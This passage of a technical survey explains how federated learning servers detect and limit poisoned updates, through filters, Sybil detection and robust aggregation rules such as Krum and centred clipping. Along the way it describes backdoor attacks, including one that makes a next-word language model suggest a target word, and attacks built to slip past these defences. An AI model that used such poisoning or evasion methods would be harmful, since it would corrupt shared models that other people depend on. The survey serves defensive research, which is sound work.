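Next, it counts the units whose share exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest share. The fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of possible answers, whichever is larger. For a model with at least 100 possible answers, this means counting the units that changed more than a tenth as much as the most-changed unit. The server labels an update suspicious if its count is at most half the median count.

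In a model with four possible answers, the cut-off is half of the largest change. A node whose units changed by 4, 3, 3 and 3 gets a count of four, because every change exceeds the cut-off of 2. A node with changes of 10, 1, 1 and 1 gets a count of one, which is suspicious if the median count is four. Multiplying this node's whole update by ten would not change its count, because the cut-off would also be ten times larger.

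The server then groups nodes that seem to have similar training data, based on the changes in the last layer and on how each trained model responds to 20,000 random inputs. If at least a third of a group's members are labeled suspicious, the server removes the whole group. Otherwise, it keeps all of them. An honest node labeled suspicious can therefore stay if enough of the similar nodes look normal. Finally, the server clips the remaining updates to the median length and averages them.

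Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on a model that suggests the next word, trained on Reddit posts. Ten of the 100 nodes in each round tried to make the model suggest "delicious" after a phrase about pasta. DeepSight removed only those ten nodes' updates, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. It also separated malicious from honest nodes without error in a test on device traffic, where 25% of the nodes were attackers. FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, stopped the Reddit backdoor too, but only 20% of the updates it removed were manipulated, which means it discarded about 39 honest updates along with the ten malicious ones.

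DeepSight needs both its filter and its clipping. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over nine types of device, when malicious nodes tried to hide different numbers of attack patterns from a traffic monitor.

| | 1 pattern | 2 patterns | 4 patterns | 13 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80% | 42% | 44% |
| Clipping only | 88% | 56% | 14% | 12% |
| Filter only | 0% | 7% | 30% | 43% |
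| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A single pattern makes the training data narrow, which the filter detects. Thirteen patterns make the data look more varied, but learning them all requires a larger update, which clipping scales down. The filter can also miss a weakly trained backdoor. When only 5% of a malicious node's training data was used to train the backdoor, the filter missed every manipulated update, but clipping kept the attack from working.

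The method could still wrongly flag an honest node whose data is narrow, such as a clinic that treats one disease. The vote does not protect such a node if no other node resembles it. The method also estimates which labels are common in a node's data, which is the kind of information federated learning is supposed to keep from the server.

### Cheaper screening for small devices and language models

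Comparing all pairs of updates takes much more computation as a network grows. Fifty nodes make 1,225 pairs and 1,000 nodes make 499,500, and each comparison may involve millions of parameters. TinyGuard avoids this by reducing each update to a short fingerprint. It includes several measures of length, each layer's share of the total, the average and skew of the entries, the proportion close to zero, and how much of the change is concentrated in a few parameters. The server takes the median fingerprint and removes nodes whose fingerprints are unusually far from it. This suits small devices because nodes do no extra work, although the reduction in computation is on the server.

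Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 50 nodes, 20% of them malicious. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was between 95% and 98% under four attacks. They also trained an image model with 22 million parameters. In this test, nodes changed and sent only 1% of the parameters, as is common when adapting large models, and accuracy on pictures of clothing was 68% to 72%. A robust aggregation rule that drops extreme values for each parameter did about equally well in both tests.

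Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the detector. With reversed updates, MNIST accuracy is 95.3% in the main comparison but 67.8% in a later test with the same number of nodes and share of attackers. Detection precision stays near 0.80 at every threshold tried, but 80% of the nodes were honest, so honest updates would also make up 80% of those kept if the filter removed no updates. Reversal is hard to detect with this fingerprint because it changes only the signs of the average and the skew, leaving the lengths, layer shares and concentration unchanged.

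For language models, Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, screen only the normalisation layers. These layers keep the signals inside the network within a steady range, and they hold a tiny part of its parameters. The server records how each node's training changed them and keeps the latest record from every node it has seen. For each of these parameters, it computes the median change *m* and the typical distance from that median, *d*. It then scores a node's change *s* as

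*z* = (*s* − *m*) / *d*

If the median change is 0.02, the typical distance is 0.01 and a node's change is 0.05, then *z* is 3. The node's deviation score is the median absolute value of *z* over all these parameters.

The server next tests whether the nodes in the round look like one population or two. If one population fits the data better, it keeps all the nodes. If two fit better, it keeps only the group with the lower deviation. Some older methods always split the nodes into two groups, so they throw out honest nodes even when nobody is attacking.

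Li and colleagues tested FedLNS on three small language models with 200 nodes, 40% of which trained on wrong target words. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. FedLNS gave lower perplexity than the best of six other defences on all three models, by up to 19%. Screening starts only after the server has received updates from half of the nodes, and the global model does not change until then. With 20 random nodes in each round, this takes about seven rounds. The design assumes that nodes keep the same identity throughout, and it does not cover Sybil nodes or attackers who deliberately imitate honest changes in the normalisation layers.

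### Nodes that are too alike

FoolsGold, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, treats similarity between nodes' updates as a warning sign. Sybil nodes working towards one goal repeatedly send updates that point the same way, while updates from honest nodes with different data vary more. In the paper's demonstration of the attack, ten honest nodes each held images of one digit. Adding two Sybil nodes with images of 1 labelled as 7 made the model classify 96% of 1s as 7s, compared with 36% when only one was added.

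A single round is too noisy to show this pattern reliably, so the server adds up all the updates each node has sent since training began and computes the cosine similarity between these totals. A "pardoning" step then protects honest nodes that happen to resemble a Sybil node. If node *j* has a closer match elsewhere than node *i* does, the server reduces the similarity to *j* that counts against *i*. The server then gives each node a weight of 1 minus its highest adjusted similarity to any other node.

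Suppose two Sybil nodes have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.30 to an honest node. Pardoning multiplies the honest node's 0.30 by 0.30/0.98, which gives 0.09. Subtracting from 1 gives the honest node a weight of 0.91 and each Sybil node a weight of 0.02. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) explains that the server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, because FoolsGold assumes that at least one node is honest. Each Sybil node ends up with about 2% of the honest node's weight, and adding more Sybil nodes would not help the attacker much.

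FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of attackers, but honest nodes must have different data from one another. FLAME and TinyGuard instead assume that honest nodes resemble each other and attackers stand out. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues show how much this choice matters. The tests included Adaptive Federated Averaging, which removes outliers. The table gives attack success rates for the same type of backdoor attack.

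| | Reddit posts | CIFAR-10 images | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How honest data differ | Strongly | Hardly at all | Partly |
| No defence | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| FoolsGold (distrusts near-copies) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive Federated Averaging (distrusts outliers) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| FLAME (outliers, clipping and noise) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reddit users write about different things, so FoolsGold could pick out the attackers by how similar their updates were. In the CIFAR-10 test, each node had a random selection of images, so honest nodes' updates also looked alike, and the attack was more successful with FoolsGold than with no defence. Neither simple rule worked on device traffic, where some nodes had similar data and others did not.

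Distrusting near-copies makes sense when honest data vary widely and one attacker may run many identities. It does nothing against a lone attacker, who has no near-copy, or against attackers whose updates are unrelated. In Mahdavi and colleagues' test of the partly trained image model, nodes that sent random noise reduced accuracy under FoolsGold to 10%, no better than guessing among ten kinds of clothing. Distrusting outliers is better when honest nodes have similar data and attackers are a minority.

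Attackers can also make it misleading to judge updates by how unusual they are or how closely they match. The survey *SoK* by Zhang and colleagues includes an attack in which malicious nodes copy one honest node's update so that its data count too much. No outlier test will catch a copy of a genuine update. FoolsGold should detect the copies, but it would probably penalise the honest node as well.

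### Comparing a node with its own past

If a node's data are unusual, they are usually unusual in every round. A server that compares the node with its own history can allow for this. *FLDetector*, introduced in *FLDetector* (2022), predicts each node's next update from its previous one:

predicted *g*ᵢ(*t*) = *g*ᵢ(*t* − 1) + *H* × (*w*(*t*) − *w*(*t* − 1))

Here *g*ᵢ(*t*) is node *i*'s update in round *t*, *w*(*t*) is the global model, and *H* describes how updates change as the parameters move. Computing *H* exactly would take far too much computation for a large network, so the server estimates its effect from recent global models and aggregates.

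Suppose the model has one parameter, a node's last update was 1.0, the parameter's global value has since risen by 0.5, and *H* is −0.4. The predicted update is 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the node sends 0.9, the error is 0.1. The server divides each node's error by the sum of all nodes' errors and averages the result over several rounds to get the node's score. If the scores split into distinct groups, the server treats the nodes in the higher-scoring group as malicious.

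FLDetector aims to handle more attackers than robust aggregation can. It suits honest nodes whose updates change smoothly, but the updates of a node that trains on a small random batch each time may be hard to predict. The server also uses the same estimate of *H* for every node, although nodes with different data would need different estimates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports tests in which FLDetector often failed to identify malicious nodes when data differed between nodes. The paper proposes looking for malicious nodes after someone has found an input that the finished model gets wrong. Its method identified them almost perfectly, but it works only after the harmful model is in use.

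*Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, presents FLANDERS, a filter that treats the models nodes send over many rounds as a time series and looks for breaks in the pattern. They designed it for cases where malicious nodes far outnumber honest ones. Comparing updates with the majority is then unreliable, but comparing them with past behaviour might work, provided that the attackers have not been there from the start.

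A much simpler signal is the training loss that each node reports. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, compute how much it changes from one round to the next:

relative change = |ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(*t* − 1)| / (ℓ(*t* − 1) + a tiny constant)

The server checks the relative change in each node's loss. For example, if the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.8, the relative change is 0.1. The server flags a node when the change is too large, which may mean manipulation. It also flags a node whose loss stays high and hardly changes, because that node may not be training at all. The check takes very little computation and does not require the server to inspect updates.

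The evidence is thin, however. Bhaskar and colleagues tested five nodes, one of them malicious, on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% without it. Their attacker misreported its loss, but ordinary averaging doesn't use reported losses, so the false reports alone cannot explain the drop to 41%. The larger problem is that each node supplies the loss used to judge it, so an attacker could report a believable loss alongside a harmful update.

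### Most alarms are false when attackers are rare

Suppose 10 of 1,000 nodes are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious nodes but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 malicious nodes and 49.5 honest ones. A flagged node therefore has only a 16% chance of being malicious, even though the detector sounds accurate.

The same detector looks much better when attackers are common:

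| Malicious nodes among 1,000 | Malicious nodes flagged | Honest nodes flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 400 | 380 | 30 | 93% |

In most of the tests described above, 10% to 40% of the nodes were attackers. Precision would fall sharply in a large phone network where, say, one device in 1,000 is compromised, because this detector would raise about 50 false alarms to find that device.

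Heterogeneous data also raise the false-alarm rate because more honest updates look unusual. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) says existing detectors often mistake honest nodes for malicious ones, especially when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to damage the whole model.

Losing 50 honest nodes at random would hardly affect a network of 1,000. But screening flags nodes for being unusual, so the 50 may include most speakers of a minority language or the one hospital with many cases of a rare disease. The defence can then have a similar effect to the blocking attack described earlier. Overall accuracy may again barely change, so the operator should measure accuracy separately for small groups and check whether flagged nodes share a region, language or type of device.

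### Acting on a suspicion

Waiting for repeated evidence can reduce false alarms. If the server acts only when the detector flags a node in three rounds, it will catch 8.6 of the 10 malicious nodes on average and just 0.12 of the 990 honest ones. But this calculation assumes that errors in different rounds are independent. If the same 50 honest nodes trigger the alarm every time because of their data, three rounds are no better than one. A detector that compares each node's updates with its earlier ones is less likely to keep flagging the same honest nodes. Repeated evidence is seldom available from phones because most take part only once per model.

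The server can also reduce a suspicious node's weight instead of removing it. If one of five nodes gets a weight of 0.1 and the others keep a weight of 1, its share of the average falls from 20% to 2.4%. An honest node flagged by mistake can still contribute a little. The server also has to limit the magnitude of updates, or an attacker could make up for the lower weight by sending a larger update.

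Loss-trend detection also lets a flagged node regain its full weight. When the server flags a node, it sets a counter to a fixed number and lowers it by one after each normal round. With a starting value of 3, a node flagged in round 10 has reduced weight in rounds 10, 11 and 12 and regains its full weight in round 13, unless the server flags it again. Bhaskar and colleagues kept this period short so that honest nodes would recover quickly, but this also limits the penalty for an attacker who misbehaves only occasionally.

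Reputation scores reflect a longer history of each node's behavior. A server might compute a node's new score as 0.9 times its old score plus 0.1 times the latest result, with 1 for a normal update and 0 for a suspicious one. A node with a perfect record would drop to 0.9 after one bad round and to 0.73 after three in a row. The score helps separate occasional accidents from persistent trouble, but a patient attacker can build up a high score and then send malicious updates before it falls far, as in the on-off attacks described earlier.

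Choosing a starting score is also difficult. If newcomers start with high scores, an attacker can escape a bad record by registering again. If they start with low scores, honest newcomers have little influence, and phones that take part only once may never gain more. Reputation scores therefore work best where an administrator controls registration and nodes stay for many rounds.

Another approach, *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to recover honest outliers before the server excludes them. It assumes that the server already knows at least two honest nodes. The server reduces each update to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, then groups nearby updates, using the distance between the known honest nodes as a guide. Next, it generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group and repeats the grouping. An honest outlier can rejoin the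 group if the artificial updates fill the gap between them, but a manipulated update close to the group may join in the same way. The server leaves the artificial updates out of the average.

When the nodes are institutions, people can settle many doubtful cases. The operator can reduce a hospital's weight for a few rounds, ask whether it has changed its scanner or patient group, and restore the weight if the explanation is credible. The operator of a phone network cannot do this for millions of anonymous devices. With so many false alarms, skipping a suspicious update from a phone or limiting its effect is safer than banning the phone.

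## Combining updates so that a minority cannot control the result

Screening misses some manipulated updates, so the server also needs to limit the damage they do. Robust aggregation does this without identifying the attackers, although several robust rules require the server to assume a maximum number of them. Below, *n* is the number of nodes in a round, *f* is the number of those nodes that are Byzantine, and *d* is the number of model parameters.

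### Why a weighted sum cannot be robust

A linear rule multiplies each update *V*ᵢ by a fixed nonzero weight λᵢ and adds up the results. Plain averaging is the case in which every weight is 1/*n*. The result by Blanchard and colleagues mentioned earlier, that one attacker can control such a rule, has a one-line proof. If node *n* wants the aggregate to equal some vector *U*, it sends

*V*ₙ = (*U* − λ₁*V*₁ − … − λₙ₋₁*V*ₙ₋₁) / λₙ

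When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except *U*.

In the earlier example, four honest nodes sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 4.0. An attacker controlling the fifth node can make the average −3 by sending 5 × (−3) − 4.0 = −19. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates will miss the exact target but can still ruin the model by sending a huge number. Weighting the nodes differently doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero, which would require the server to know who the attacker is.

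### Krum: choosing one update

The server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one attacker but not against two who cooperate, because one can shift the average to the value the other sends. Suppose three honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, one attacker sends −23, and the other sends −5. The average of all five is −5, and the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks −5.

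Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, prevents this by ignoring distant updates. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest distances to other updates. The sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate.

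With five nodes and *f* = 1, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. For the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10, both updates of 1.0 score 0.01, 1.1 and 0.9 each score 0.02, and −10 scores about 240. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

Krum can still select an attacker's update, but only if it is close to honest updates. Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which ensures that at least one of the neighbours counted in any score is honest. With 20 nodes, it tolerates up to eight attackers.

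The original proof also assumes that honest nodes estimate the gradient accurately. With 20 nodes and four attackers, the true gradient must be more than about 9.5 times as long as the typical error in one honest node's estimate. Nodes can reduce this error by using larger batches, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. The proof guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

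Krum also wastes work, because it uses one node's update and discards the rest. A variant called *m*-Krum picks an update, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has *m* updates, and averages them. With 20 nodes and four attackers, *m* can be at most nine. Both versions compare every pair of updates, so ten times as many nodes means about 100 times as much computation.

### Medians and trimmed means

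The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the nodes' *n* values for it and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. For the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values, but then drops the *f* largest and the *f* smallest and averages the rest. For the five updates, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean excludes −10 and 1.1, which gives (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97. This is slightly low because trimming removes an honest value from the top along with the manipulated one from the bottom.

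Both rules tolerate any number of attackers below half. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate they are when all honest nodes draw their data from the same source. Let each node hold *k* examples and let α be the share of Byzantine nodes. Leaving out constants and the effect of model size, the error of the trimmed mean is

α/√*k* + 1/√(*nk*)

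For bowl-shaped losses, no algorithm can improve on this error bound. The first term is the error attackers cause, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. The median adds a third term, 1/*k*, which matters when nodes hold little data. With 100 nodes, 100 examples each and 5% attackers, the three terms are 0.005, 0.01 and 0.01. With 10,000 examples each, they are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the median's disadvantage is small.

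The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point *v* that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates:

‖*v* − *x*₁‖ + ‖*v* − *x*₂‖ + … + ‖*v* − *x*ₙ‖

Here ‖ ‖ stands for length. Because the distances are not squared, an update a million units away pulls on *v* no harder than one two units away. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the five updates again give 1.0. With more parameters, no formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server starts from a guess, weights each update by 1 divided by its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as the next guess, and repeats. A few passes are usually enough.

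### Hiding a large change in one parameter

Rules that use only the distance between whole updates can miss a large change to a single parameter in a large model. Suppose honest updates vary by about 0.001 in each of a million parameters. An honest update is then about √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 away from the honest mean. An attacker can copy that mean and change one parameter by 1, which is a thousand times the normal variation. The attacker's update is then no further from the mean than an honest one, so Krum may well select it.

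El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed Bulyan in 2018 to close this gap. The server repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum until it has selected *n* − 2*f* updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to their median, which discards an extreme value in any single parameter. With 20 nodes and four attackers, it selects 12 updates and averages four values per parameter. Bulyan requires at least 4*f* + 3 nodes, so it can handle at most four attackers among 20.

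Combining updates one parameter at a time can be inaccurate for large models, because small errors in each of a million parameters can add up to a large one. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, unless the honest gradients meet extra conditions. Later guarantees for the same rules do not contain *d*, but they measure the error against the total variation over all parameters, which also grows with the size of the model.

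### Limiting length instead of choosing a middle

Norm clipping, the shortening of long updates that FLAME and DeepSight apply after filtering, can also be used alone. With a bound *C*, the server replaces an update Δ by

Δ × min(1, *C* / ‖Δ‖)

and then averages as usual. If 100 nodes take part, the bound is 1 and five nodes are malicious, the attackers' updates have a combined length of at most 5. After division by 100, they contribute at most 0.05 to the aggregate in any round. Ten attackers could contribute 0.1. The influence grows steadily with their number, and no particular share of attackers makes the rule suddenly collapse. Under secure aggregation the server cannot measure individual updates, so nodes have to prove that theirs obey the bound.

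The bound is hard to choose when honest updates are large but similar. Suppose 95 honest nodes send values close to 10. The server needs a bound of about 10 to leave them intact, but five attackers can then send −10 each and lower the average from 10 to 9.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, avoid this by measuring length from a moving centre. In their rule, centred clipping, the server starts from a guess *v*, normally the previous round's aggregate, and computes

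new *v* = *v* + (1/*n*) × Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *v*) × min(1, τ / ‖*x*ᵢ − *v*‖)

Each update can move the centre by at most τ/*n*. If the previous aggregate was 10 and τ is 0.2, the five attackers can lower the result only to 9.99. In the five-node example, a starting guess of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5 give an aggregate of 0.9, whether the fifth node sends −10 or −1,000,000.

Centred clipping takes little compute, and one pass is often enough. Each node already knows the previous aggregate and could clip its own update, so the rule can also work with secure aggregation. But its proof covers only up to 10% attackers, and the error bound is very loose. With 5% attackers, the bound on the expected squared error is 200 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the bound, and the error in their tests was far below it. The server also has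 to choose the clipping radius τ, and the right value depends on how much honest updates vary.

The table compares the rules. The third column gives the largest number of attackers among 20 nodes for which a proof exists.

| Rule | Result for 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −10 | Attackers among 20 | Computation grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 | 8 | *d* × *n*² |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 9 | *d* × *n* |
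| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 9 | *d* × *n* log *n* |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 9 | *d* × *n* per pass |
| Bulyan | needs 7 nodes | 4 | at least *d* × *n*² |
| Centred clipping | 0.9 | 2 | *d* × *n* per pass |

No rule can tolerate attackers who make up half of the nodes or more. If ten nodes send 0 and ten send 1, either group could be the honest one.

### What the rules discard when nobody attacks

Suppose four honest nodes send 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the fourth has rare data that require a larger change. The average is 2, but the median, the geometric median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are all 1. A server that uses any of these three methods ignores the fourth node in every round with updates like these. Norm clipping with a bound of 2 gives an average of 1.25, so the fourth node keeps a little of its influence.

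The coordinate-wise median can discard every node's update. If three honest nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every parameter is 0, so the model does not change. The average and the geometric median of these updates are both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

More nodes do not necessarily fix this. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A server that uses the median will settle on about 1.26 however many honest nodes it has. They also trained a model on handwritten digits in which one class made up half of the data, the next a quarter, and so on. Every node had the same mix of classes, none was malicious, and each gradient came from a single image. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean and centred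 clipping were not limited to that accuracy.

In that test, nodes could have solved the problem by using more images per gradient, but this does not work if they hold different data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, gave 20 honest nodes different digits, again with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy, Krum 90%, the geometric median 83% and the coordinate-wise median 80%. The models that lost accuracy had learned only the common digits. Centred clipping matched plain averaging because it shortens unusual updates instead of dropping them.

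An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, mentioned earlier, all malicious nodes copy one honest node. When five of 25 nodes did this and the data was heterogeneous, the defences lowered accuracy from 93% under plain averaging to 64% under the median and 37% under Krum.

### Small pushes that add up

Even with a cap of 0.05 per round, attackers who always push a parameter in the same direction can move it by 10 in 200 rounds if the honest nodes do not push back. Medians have a similar problem. The survey *SoK* by Zhang and colleagues reports that crude attacks, such as random noise or reversed updates, generally fail against Krum and the two medians, but it also describes attacks that stay within the normal variation of honest updates.

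In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then send a value slightly to one side of the mean. With 20 nodes, four of them malicious, the formula in the survey puts this value about 0.16 standard deviations below the mean. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about seven of the 16 honest nodes will send a lower value. The attackers' four values are then 8th to 11th in sorted order. The median of 20 values is the midpoint of the 10th and 11th, so it equals the value the attackers sent.

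In a single round, the attackers' push is almost impossible to notice because the average of 16 honest updates already has a random error of about 0.25 standard deviations. But the random errors point in different directions and largely cancel, so over 100 rounds they add up to only about 2.5 standard deviations, while the attackers' pushes add up to 16.

Another attack in the survey works because many proofs limit only how far the aggregate can be from the honest mean. If the honest mean is 0.5 and the proof allows an error of 1, the aggregate could be −0.3, which is within the limit but moves the model the wrong way. The attackers make this more likely by sending a small negative multiple of the honest mean.

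In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can fully prevent slow attacks if it looks only at the current round. Their proof covers every method whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the nodes' identities in each round, which includes Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean. For some bowl-shaped losses, the error never falls below the order of

δσ² / μ

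where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds do not reduce it.

The remedy is to have each node send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

*m*ᵢ(*t*) = (1 − β) × *g*ᵢ(*t*) + β × *m*ᵢ(*t* − 1)

Here *g*ᵢ(*t*) is node *i*'s gradient in round *t*. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Random errors partly cancel, which reduces the standard deviation of honest messages to about 23% of its original value. Attackers who want their messages to look honest have to shrink their pushes in proportion, so they move the model over 100 rounds by about 3.6 of the original standard deviations instead of 16. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges if nodes use momentum and the server combines the results with a sufficiently accurate robust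 rule. In their image tests, momentum generally helped every rule tested, and centred clipping did best against almost every attack.

History is useful only if the attackers are the same nodes throughout. If different nodes can be Byzantine in each round, the same lower limit applies to every method, with or without memory. Momentum also requires nodes that return in later rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones. It smooths out only the random variation within a node, so if two hospitals treat different patients, their averages will remain different however many rounds they cover.

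### How close any rule can get

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define robustness in a way that allows for such lasting differences. Take any *n* updates and any set *S* of *n* − *f* of them, and write *x̄* for the mean of the updates in *S*. A rule *F* is (*f*, κ)-robust if

‖*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *x̄*‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x̄*‖² over *S*)

The set *S* stands for the honest nodes. The condition has to hold for every possible *S* because the server cannot identify which nodes are honest. The right-hand side is the variation among the updates from the nodes in *S*, multiplied by a number κ that should be as small as possible. If all honest nodes send the same update, the variation is zero and the rule has to return that update.

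No rule can have κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is 4/12, or one third, with 20 nodes and *f* = 4. Suppose 16 nodes send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, they all sent the same value, so the rule must return 0. But the four that sent 1 could instead be honest nodes with rare data, and four of the nodes that sent 0 could be malicious. The honest values are then 12 zeros and four ones, with a mean of 0.25 and a variation of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The rule still returns 0 because it received the same 20 numbers, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is one third of the variation.

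Allouah and colleagues also calculated values of κ that they could guarantee for the common rules, using a version of Krum that counts slightly more neighbours. Their formulas give these numbers:

| | 20 nodes, 4 Byzantine | 100 nodes, 5 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Krum | 8 | 6.3 |

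As attackers become rarer, the value for the trimmed mean approaches zero, but the values for Krum and the medians do not, because a single attacker can change their result when the honest nodes are almost evenly split. For example, if half of the honest nodes send −1 and half send 1, their mean is 0, but one attacker sending 1 makes the median 1.

### The error that training cannot remove

The same limit carries over from one round to the whole of training. Let *G*² be a bound on how much honest nodes' gradients vary around their mean because of differences in their data. After *T* rounds with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues guarantee a model at which the squared length of the honest nodes' average gradient is at most

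4κ*G*² + (a constant) / *T*

The second term disappears with more training. The first does not, unless the honest nodes have the same data and *G* is zero.

Part of this floor is unavoidable. Suppose the loss on 16 nodes is lowest when a parameter is 0, and the loss on four others is lowest when it is 4. If the four are malicious, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and four of the 16 are malicious, the right answer is the mean of twelve 0s and four 4s, which is 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least 0.5 away from one of the two answers. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below ¼ × *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) × *G*². With 20 nodes and four attackers, this limit is *G*²/12. The guaranteed value for the trimmed mean is about 11*G*², roughly 130 times as large.

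The bucketing paper by Karimireddy and colleagues describes an exception, which arises when a model is large enough to fit every honest node's data at once. As training nears that solution, the honest gradients all shrink to zero, so they differ less and attackers have less variation to hide in. Training can then reach the optimum if attackers are few enough relative to the remaining differences. One model can plausibly fit every node's image labels, since a large network can learn that a car with snow on it and a car without are both cars. But it cannot fit all the data when the same input needs different answers on different nodes, as when users in two regions would finish a sentence differently.

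More recent work still treats heterogeneous data as the main weakness of these rules. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states that Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan give significantly less protection on such data, especially against small and adaptive manipulations.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The server can reduce differences between honest updates by bucketing them before it applies a robust rule. It shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of *s*, averages each group, and applies the median or another robust rule to the averages. For example, honest updates of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in groups of two have averages of 1 and 3, however they are shuffled. The median of these averages is 2, which is also the mean of the four updates, so the node with rare data now affects the result.

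However, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. With 20 nodes in groups of two, four attackers can control up to four of the ten averages, which doubles their share from 20% to 40%. Groups of three would give seven averages, and the attackers could control four of them, a majority. For *n* nodes and *f* attackers, the largest safe group size is *n*/(2*f*), rounded down, which is two here. Even groups of two are too large for the original version of Krum, which needs more than ten inputs to handle four bad ones.

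Groups of two were enough to recover much of the lost accuracy in the test with 20 honest nodes and different digits. The coordinate-wise median rose from 80% to 96%, the geometric median from 83% to 97%, and Krum from 90% to 93%.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing depends on chance. If the shuffle puts similar updates in the same groups, the differences remain, and attackers can exploit them in that round. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

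Suppose eight honest nodes send −1, eight send 1, and four attackers also send 1. The honest mean is 0, but the median is 1 because 12 of the 20 values are 1. Mixing replaces each 1 with the average of twelve 1s and four −1s, which is 0.5, and each −1 with the average of eight 1s and eight −1s, which is 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.5, half the original error. Mixing always gives this result, whereas bucketing in pairs gives a median of 0 in about 92% of shuffles but 1, the same as without bucketing, in about one shuffle in 600.

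The guarantee for mixing is that it changes a rule's κ to at most

8*f*/(*n* − *f*) × (κ + 1)

This helps when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 100 nodes, Krum's guaranteed value falls from 6.1 to 0.6. But with four among 20, the factor is 2, so the new guaranteed value is 2(κ + 1), which is always larger than κ. For Krum, it rises from 8 to 18. The formula guarantees an improvement for Krum only when fewer than about 10% of the nodes are malicious.

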